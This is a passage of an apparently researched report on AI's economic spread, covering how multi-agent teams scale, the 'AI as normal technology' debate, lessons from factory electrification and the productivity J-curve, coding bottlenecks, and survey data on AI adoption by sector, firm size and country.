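Four agents are too few to show how output grows in a large team. *Swarm scaling* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, provides the estimate most directly relevant to the coordination threshold. As Imas and colleagues report it, output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents produce between 9 and 23 times as much as one. Output per member would keep rising with team size only if the power were above 1. In the worked example, powers this low would make the best team size between two and five copies.

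Ord also found that adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. A company that only wants the most work from its computing budget would therefore usually do better to extend one agent's run first. But many users also care about time, which the estimate leaves out, and 100 agents can finish in an afternoon work that might take one agent days.

*Agensh* (2026) tests that advantage. It gave teams of different sizes, made up of copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, six hours on each of five demanding tasks and recorded the share of automated tests their work passed.

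| Agents | Average over five tasks | The "pandoc" task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Scores kept rising with team size, which is evidence against the idea that large teams always hinder their own work. But the agents had a six-hour time limit and no limit on computing. If every agent worked the full six hours, 128 agents used 128 times as much agent time as one and scored about 50% higher. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents on the pandoc task added only 4.1 points. Large teams are therefore useful to someone with a deadline and a large budget, but poor value for someone paying for each hour of agent time.

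*Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a mathematics contest, using chains of 2 to 64 agents in which each agent continued the previous one's reasoning. Accuracy rose both with more agents and with more steps per agent. With 64 agents, it was 68.2% when the first agent chose the number of steps and 73.5% when each agent took 64 steps. The larger teams in both experiments also did more work, so neither experiment shows that teamwork produced the whole gain. Other studies have found that gains level off or reverse as teams grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists the usual explanations as repeated work, too little variety among the agents and growing coordination overhead.

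### The case for one stronger model

If a better model could do everything that a team does, patchwork AGI would be at most a short stage before a single general system. The worked example makes this look likely. The human team's advantage comes from averaging (5, 5), so an AI with equal coordination overtakes the team once it scores more than 5 on both skills, even if it scores below the specialists' 9.

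The case for a team of AI specialists is also weaker because their developer can combine them into one model. People can't merge their skills this way, so a coder and a writer have to work together. In the distillation experiment by Ma and colleagues, one model kept 94% of the gains of three specialists. Suppose a base model scores (1, 1) on coding and writing, and its developer trains a coding agent that scores (9, 1) and a writing agent that scores (1, 9). As a team, they have a competence of 5. A single model that kept 94% of each gain would score about 8.5 on both skills and have a competence of 8.5. These scores are illustrative, but the difference is large enough that complementary skill looks like a weak reason for teams when one company controls all the specialists and can train a single model from them.

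In earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that the benefits of teams shrink as the underlying models improve and that the best models often beat teams. In a September 2026 interview reported by Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI researchers also say that agents trained together tend to settle into working separately. However, Brown's figure is one insider's judgement, and companies have put much more effort into training single agents.

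A stronger model also makes a stronger team member. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, more capable models did better in every arrangement, so a team of strong agents should be compared with one strong agent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better base models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy" of failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are excellent. This is a good reason to design teams more carefully, but an equally good reason to avoid using a team for work that one agent can do.

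A team of cheap specialist agents can cost more than a single general model, because coordination also uses tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that a centralised team used about 3.9 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. At that ratio, the team would still be about 60% cheaper than the general model alone if the specialists cost a tenth as much per token, but almost twice as expensive if they cost half as much.

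The speed and access that a team of agents provides are harder for a single model to replace. Even a very capable model can't read 500 company filings at once without running as several copies, which can help a lot when the parts of a task are independent, as financial analysis shows. Greater capability also doesn't give a model permission to see another organisation's records. Settling a claim might require both a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent, even if they ran on the same model, because each could open only its own organisation's files.

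## The steps from a working system to widespread use

A hospital's AI agent and an insurer's might be able to settle a claim years before either organisation lets them try. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains delays of this kind. It divides technological change into four steps, which *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay from Second Thoughts, lists in order as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, such as a way of training models, and innovation turns the resulting capability into a product. The essay counts changes to laws, norms and the way people work as part of diffusion.

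Different people control each step, and tracking each one requires different data. The last column below follows Narayanan's World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Step | Who decides | What usually delays it | Where progress shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Research laboratories and their funders | Researchers crowding into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies that build products | Unreliable results, missing data, fitting the product to the job | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
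| Adoption | Workers, managers and consumers | Time to learn, safety, liability | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Executives, professional bodies, regulators, legislators | Redesigning work, changing rules | Economic statistics |

### From a capability to a product

GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks favour what is easy to measure, which in law means recalling and applying rules. A product for lawyers also has to handle the rest of their work, which is unlike answering exam questions.

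The system also has to be reliable, and errors add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Checks along the way can catch some mistakes, but somebody has to build the checks. A company with an impressive demonstration can therefore still be a long way from having a product it can sell.

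Results from one place may not hold in another. Epic, a US supplier of hospital software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms, according to the essay passage quoted by Second Thoughts.

Some of the data that would fix such problems is hard to get. Companies keep valuable knowledge as trade secrets, privacy rules restrict access to records, and employees often know workplace practices that no one has written down. Developers then have to learn from real use, so innovation depends partly on adoption. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became better than any person after about three hours of training because it could play against itself, but developers of driverless cars had to wait for the cars to encounter real traffic.

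### From a product to regular use

Adoption figures can be high when use is still light. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The accompanying estimate of the labour productivity gain was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it.

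People who have access to a capability may still not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the figure of less than 1% as evidence of slow diffusion, but the later rise suggests that a better product can sometimes remove the need for users to learn anything.

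Liability makes people cautious about what they hand over to AI. Doctors, who work under malpractice law, professional codes and rules on medical devices, can use AI a good deal without letting it make decisions. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

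An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but changing who signs off a diagnosis may require a hospital, an insurer and a regulator to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as an example of how long such changes can take. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and no single airline can modernise it.

### How factories electrified

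The best-known case of slow diffusion is the electric motor, which Paul David (1990) compared with the computer. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and 3% of homes had electric light (8% in towns and cities). Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%, although some engineers already understood what electricity could do for a factory.

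In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to closely packed machines. Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email* that owners often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger savings came in the 1920s, when factories began to put a separate motor on each machine. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper, lists what this allowed. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and single-storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, and could stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest.

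Manufacturers had good reason to keep a working steam plant, so the best electric factories appeared first in industries that were growing fast enough to need new buildings, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. The new layouts also needed people who knew how to design them. David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, describes how architects and electrical engineers had to work out the details in many kinds of factory before the method could spread. Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that David found a link between installing electric motors and a five-percentage-point acceleration in productivity growth between 1919 and 1929.

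A law firm that pastes contracts into a chatbot but keeps the same staffing, deadlines and hourly fees is like the owner who kept the shafts. But David (1989) warned that the comparison with information technology has many limitations if taken too literally. The law firm has no building to replace, so its change could be much cheaper. Its investment is in procedures, contracts and habits, and nobody knows how long those last.

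### What the lags in other technologies measure

Electrification is a single, famous case, so it may not be typical. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and reports an average lag of 41 years.

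These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, but not how heavily people use it afterwards (its intensity of use). *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the two by fitting a common curve to each technology's spread. A later arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and lighter use moves it down. If telephones reached one country in 1890 and settled at 60 per 100 people, and reached another in 1920 and settled at 20, the second country's lag would be 30 years longer and its intensity of use a third as high.

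Comin and Mestieri (2013), in an earlier version of the same paper, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive but falling behind in how much they use them. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's sample, developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

The 45-year average is a poor guide for AI, because a chatbot can be available in most of the world on the day of its release, which makes the arrival lag close to zero. The figures on intensity, however, give no reason to expect equal use. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve no longer describes how technologies spread once the measure includes how intensively people use them. A forecaster who fits such a curve to the number of people with an AI account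 may predict the number of accounts well but not the amount of work done with AI.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

Reorganising work takes time that workers would otherwise spend producing things. Companies gain assets such as clean records, trained staff and better procedures, but economic statistics count little of this as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall when a useful technology arrives and rise later, a pattern that economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson's favourite historical example is the factory motor, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition*.

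A hypothetical company has 100 employees, who each make one unit a year. In the first year, it moves 10 of them from production to reorganising the work around AI. In the last column, a year of one employee's reorganising work counts as one unit, the same as a year of one employee's production at the start.

| Year | Employees reorganising work | Units per production worker | Units produced | Units plus value of reorganising |
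|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.12 | 106.4 | 111.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 120 | 120 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, though the company is no less productive. Measured productivity then rises by 33% from the first year to the fourth, which overstates the true improvement of 20%.

A technology that doesn't work would also produce the fall in the first year, so weak productivity statistics at that point neither refute nor support the J-curve. It would help to know what the company's employees were doing. A later rise is plausible if ten of them were rebuilding its procedures, but much less so if they were correcting the AI's mistakes.

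### Where the gains in coding stop

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because each stage leaves a public record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to be using AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately.

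The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, supervised agents write and edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and return finished changes. The table shows the increase in activity at each stage of production, from earliest to last, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project.

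| Stage | Autocomplete | Added by supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases to users | +10% | +20% | Not reported |

The columns add up to the study's headline results, increases of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. These aren't quite comparable, because only the figure for commits includes autonomous agents. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

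For example, suppose a team can write 10 features a week, review 12 and test 11, so it ships 10. If AI lets the team write 28, it ships only 11, because testing is now the slowest step, and unfinished work piles up at review and testing. A tool that writes code even faster would not help the team ship more, but another tester would let it ship 12, the most it can review.

Real stages are a little more flexible, since a reviewer can skim when the queue is long. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula for how much of a gain at one stage passes to the next. If output at one stage is multiplied by *A*, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

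(*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

*θ* is how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in its input, and *σ* is how easily that input can substitute for human effort. At *σ* = 0, no substitution is possible, as on the production line above. The best fit to the autocomplete results was *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* is −3.

With those values, the formula converts autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code into increases of 54% in files and 9% in releases, close to the 51% and 10% in the table. Even if *A* grew without limit, releases would rise by only about 9.5% according to the formula, so autocomplete had already achieved nearly all of the gain available from faster typing.

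Supervised agents got past that limit, with a 20% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents' help with later stages, such as summarising changes for review, and they expect the bottleneck to keep moving as tools improve. But the increase varied by tool when each was analysed separately, at 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for the other two.

App stores show another bottleneck after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, didn't rise with it. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps weren't much good or people couldn't find them, and the data don't show which.

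These results are observational, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were getting busier. The researchers checked this with Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Commits rose by about 23% after developers adopted it, which is too little to explain the effect of the agents. More seriously, the study covers little of the software companies write for their own use, which never reaches an app store and may save them a great deal of work.

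### The case for much faster diffusion

People can use a new AI model on phones and laptops they already own, whereas a factory owner in 1899 had to buy motors and wiring to use electric power, and a family in the 1990s had to buy a computer. The study of US adults found that 40% were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. In a 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that even this comparison is too conservative, because social media, search engines and smartphones are more like AI and took years, not decades, to become common.

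A general system may also need less integration than earlier technologies did. Companies had to rearrange their work around an electric motor or a database, but an agent that can read email, open the existing booking program and fill in the same forms as a new employee could fit into the work as it is. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job. If that happens, the cost of fitting AI into a company's work falls for many tasks at once, and companies can start saving money before they redesign their work.

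Where integration is still necessary, AI can do some of it. Connecting two databases, converting old records, writing instructions for staff and testing a system on last year's cases are mostly work with text and code, which is what language models do best. oliviahelens points out that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. This ability to help with integration is perhaps AI's biggest difference from electrification. A motor couldn't design the factory around it, so the new factory designs spread only as fast as architects and engineers gained experience. Once an AI system has learned to reorganise an accounts department, its developer can copy it to a thousand companies.

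Competition could also spread AI faster than existing organisations can change, because they can lose customers to ones that never had to change. Second Thoughts mentions start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. If a new accountancy firm built around AI had 1% of a market and doubled its share each year, it would have 32% after five years. Few companies grow that fast, but the old firms' habits would hardly slow the new firm down unless customers shared them.

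These arguments are strongest in fields where customers can easily switch suppliers and nobody needs a licence. They are weaker in hospitals, where a start-up can't offer surgery without approval, and in courts, which have no competitors. A sector can contain both kinds of work, so a hospital might change its billing in a year but take ten years to change its prescribing rules.

### The dispute over "normal technology"

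Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI will follow the pattern of other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, with its effects on the economy unfolding over decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so when GPT-5 disappointed some users and interest in their essay rose, they wrote in their newsletter that a weak model was no reason to agree with them.

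AI as Normal Technology accepts that software now reaches users at once, but argues that this removes only one of many delays and has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". It also objects to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, on the grounds that two months is too short for people to change how they work and that a year later the number had apparently grown only to 200 million. The objection to the chart is fair, but it has become less convincing as an argument about AI, since sign-ups are not the only evidence. A reader commenting on the paper pointed to AI companies' recurring revenue, which has grown faster than almost any other industry's. Customers who keep paying are probably using the product, though some of the revenue may come from trials that companies later drop.

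Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, thinks the main disagreement is over whether AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this wouldn't remove the delays outside the laboratory, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. Their answer is convincing for clinical trials, which have to wait for patients to get better or worse, but less so for reviewing code or converting records, where the delay comes from a shortage of skilled workers, whose work a better model might do.

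oliviahelens makes a different objection. The critique accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But slow institutions tell us about institutions, it argues, and not about the technology they are slow to adopt. Earlier machines helped people think, while AI can do the thinking itself, so it may belong in a category of its own even if it spreads gradually. This leaves much less disagreement about the pace of adoption in the next ten years than the titles of the two essays suggest.

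Another commenter on AI as Normal Technology asks what evidence would refute the thesis if both slow and fast diffusion can count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor have made this question harder to answer by describing their central claim as almost tautological to people who share their assumptions. But they do make one testable claim, that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion.

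The most direct test is to see what happens when a model improves but the organisations using it stay the same. Demirer and colleagues found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits declined and then levelled off under two versions of the underlying model, but rose sharply with the third, Opus 4.5. This favours the faster view, but commits are an early step towards widespread use. If releases and the use of new software rose in the same way after a new model, without companies hiring more reviewers or changing their procedures, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their view would gain support if code waiting for review kept accumulating through several more generations of models.

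Hours of use would be more informative than numbers of users, because the two views differ over how deeply AI enters people's work. Comparing new companies with old ones in the same field would also help. If firms built around AI took over a large share of a market within a few years, the slow pace of change inside established firms would matter much less than the history of electrification suggests. If the new firms ran into the same delays over liability, data and customers' trust, those delays would have to come from the work itself or the rules around it, and a better model alone wouldn't remove them.

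## How far AI has spread in each sector

Most statistics on AI use count users rather than hours of use, and the count varies widely depending on whom the surveyors ask. For the United States in late 2025, well-run surveys gave figures from 18% to 78%.

### The Census Bureau's count

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. The sample is about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees. The Bureau splits them into six groups and sends the questionnaire to a different group every two weeks, so each business answers about once every 12 weeks.

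In late 2025 the Bureau added more detailed questions on AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of workers raises the rate to 32%, because large firms use AI more. About 117,000 businesses responded, but the response rate was only around 10%, so the results could be off if firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to respond.

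The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common (52% of users), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write its catalogue therefore counts as an AI user.

Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, so a business that used it only for other work would probably have answered no. The question now covers "any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the old series rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and that the new wording then produced a jump to about 18%. A chart that joins the two series would show AI use nearly doubling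 in a single autumn, although most of that rise came from the change in wording.

The jump was also proportionally larger in manufacturing than in professional services. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), imply that reported AI use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. This difference makes sense if manufacturers use AI mainly for office work, which the old question didn't cover. A consultancy could already have said yes to that question because its reports are its product.

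The survey changed a second time in October 2026, after a presidential order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives different examples of use, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording. The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, however, the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small overall fall is poor evidence that firms had stopped using AI. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but it is safer not to compare results from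 before and after the change.

### Rates by sector and firm size

In the last survey before the renaming, which covered the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of firms used AI. The rate had been 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's running record of the Census results.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys, enough to cover all six groups of businesses, and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October 2026. The rate was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99 and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. It varied little among smaller firms, at 21% to 22% for those with five to 19 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

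These averages are steadier than single surveys, but they can still mislead over a few months. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use among large firms falling from around 14% to 12%. On the new question, the large firms' rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to over 40% in October.

The table compares sectors using Allen's figures, plus a health care rate from Kent Applied's data. The first column shows the average of the last four Census surveys of 2025. The second comes from a separate survey of workers, and its manufacturing figure is calculated from the growth Allen reports.

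| Sector | Firms using AI, late 2025 | Workers using generative AI for their job, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Health care and social assistance | 20% | – |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | About 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |
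| All sectors | 18% | 41% |

The "information" sector includes publishing, software and telecommunications businesses. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that education also ranked near the top for AI adoption in responses to the Census Bureau's more detailed questions, while construction, transport and agriculture were below 10%.

Later sector figures are less complete. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, based on answers collected up to 3 May 2026. The rates for information and finance had not changed significantly since December. Sector estimates have standard errors of about one to three percentage points, according to EIG, a US think tank, so a rise of two or three points in one sector could be due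 to chance.

AI use in health care rose from 18.1% in mid-November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, but the first reading was unusually low and the second unusually high. In 12-week averages, the sector's lead over the economy as a whole shrank from 2.9 to 1.8 percentage points. Within the sector, nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

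As in the earlier comparison of five fields, AI use is highest where people work mainly with text and figures, and lowest where they cook, build or drive. The share of firms using AI understates its reach more in some sectors than in others. In manufacturing, the share of workers using generative AI is more than three times the share of firms using any AI, while in the information sector it is less than twice. One likely reason is that a few big manufacturers employ much of the sector's workforce.

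### Why other surveys give higher figures

The worker figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run every quarter. The executive figures below come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which received 1,032 responses to its AI questions.

| Survey, late 2025 | What the percentage refers to | Result |
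|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | Workers whose employer did so | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |

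The easiest difference to check is whether adoption rates are weighted by firms or by workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If about 23% of the small firms use AI and the other size groups use it at Willison's October rates, then about 23% of all firms use AI, but about 34% of workers work at a firm that does.

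Allen thinks the biggest cause of the gaps between surveys is probably that they sample and count different things. But weighting can't explain most of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the executive survey's 78%. Weighting the Census Bureau's rate by employment raises it to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points. The executive survey's rate is still 69% when each firm counts equally.

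Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest of the gap. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data, and a firm that uses any of them counts as using AI. The Census question leaves respondents to decide what AI is, and some may still think it refers to substantial use, as the old question did. Executives may also know about projects that the person filling in the Census form doesn't, and may feel some pressure to say that their company uses AI.

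The worker survey conflicts with the Census in a different way. Bonney and colleagues also asked whether a firm's workers used AI for any tasks. Firms that said yes employed 41% of the workforce, the same as the share of workers who say they use AI. For both figures to be right, nearly everyone in those firms would have to use it. More likely, many firms don't know that their staff use AI, or people who answer online surveys use it more than most. The worker survey also covers people outside the Census sample, such as government employees.

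Adoption figures also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup, a polling company, surveyed 23,717 employed adults in early 2026. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) reports that half of them used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a more recent figure for weekly use, also 28%, from a study involving Gallup.

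The Census is the best source for the share of businesses that use AI, and the worker survey is the best source for the share of people who use it at work. Allen treats the executives' figure of 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who could have access to AI tools through their employer.

AI use has grown especially fast among managers. The share using generative AI for work rose from 49.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 71.9% a year later (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The FRED Blog, using data from the same survey, reports that people are also using AI for a larger share of their work hours and saving more time.

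### What AI companies' own data add

AI companies can see what people ask their models, so their usage data doesn't depend on people's memory. Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in February 2025, matched a large sample of conversations with its assistant Claude to the tasks in the O*NET database. About 37% of the conversations fell under computer and mathematical occupations, which employ only about 3% of US workers. Arts and media occupations, which include writing and editing, came next with about 10%.

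*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study of OpenAI's data, found that only about 4% of messages concerned computer programming. Writing was the most common use at work, and most messages had nothing to do with work. The difference from Anthropic's data probably reflects the two companies' customers more than the economy, since Claude was especially popular with programmers. The two studies also used different categories.

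Company data have other biases. Both studies covered only personal accounts, so they missed much of the use that employers pay for. Sorting conversations by task also doesn't identify the user's occupation. If a teacher asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, the software may count it as computer work. And the share of conversations doesn't measure how many workers use AI, because one programmer may send 200 requests a day while 200 nurses send one each.

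In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used survey data to link workers' reported AI use to detailed occupations and tasks, then compared that use with economists' scores of how exposed each job is to AI. The scores explained some of the variation in use, but far from all of it. Forecasts that rank occupations by what AI could do will therefore often be wrong about which ones use it.

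### Other countries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts the share of firms using AI across its member countries at 20.3% in 2025, close to the American rate. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the OECD's review, gives a rate of 52.1% for firms with at least 250 employees. Far more firms still used older digital technologies, with 54.6% using cloud computing and 37.7% analysing large datasets. AI use was again higher in information technology, professional services and finance than in construction, transport and hotels.

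Surveys of executives give higher figures abroad as well. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI.

British finance has some of the highest rates of AI adoption. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate the industry, surveyed 196 firms for their 2026 report. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The corresponding US rate is about 34%, but that sample has far more small firms, so the gap doesn't show which country is ahead. In the British survey, 80% of firms were deploying AI agents, but only 2% had any with broad autonomy.

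### General chatbots and sector-specific tools

The main Census question doesn't distinguish between general and specialised systems. A clinic that drafts letters with ChatGPT and one that reads scans with a certified program both count as users. Other surveys give some idea of the split, and most suggest that general models now account for most new use.

In 2018 the Census Bureau asked about five kinds of AI, mostly narrow: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automatically guided vehicles. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, or just over 18% weighted by employment. Every sector had some firms using narrow AI by then, but very few.

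Text generation with language models is now the most common kind of AI in the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, followed by the creation of images and other visual content, then machine learning for data processing. In the Atlanta survey, 78% of workers are at firms that use some kind of AI, and 54% are at firms that use language models. That leaves 24% at firms that report using only older or more specialised kinds.

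The shift towards general AI models is clearest in British finance. Foundation models made up 17% of the AI uses that firms reported in 2024, and generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems they reported in 2026. The two measures differ, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Some of the generative systems will be specialist tools built on general models, which the survey doesn't separate from plain chatbots.

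A Goldman Sachs survey of American small businesses comes closest to separating the use of general AI systems from that of narrow tools. Among owners who used AI, 86% used stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 54% used AI features inside software such as QuickBooks or Microsoft 365. Only 12% had custom-built tools, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Nearly three-quarters paid less than $100 a month or nothing at all. The cost of putting a general model to work on everyday writing and analysis was evidently low enough for these businesses, but few had paid to adapt one further.

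In a survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of the 2,473 respondents used AI, compared with 21% to 28% of small firms in the Census. All the respondents had completed a Goldman Sachs business programme, so they don't represent small firms in general. Even in this group, only 18% of those using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

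All these surveys probably undercount narrow AI, because people often use it without noticing, as with the model inside Google's search engine. For example, a shop may tell the Census that it doesn't use AI even though its card terminal uses a model to check every payment for fraud.

### Effects that firms report

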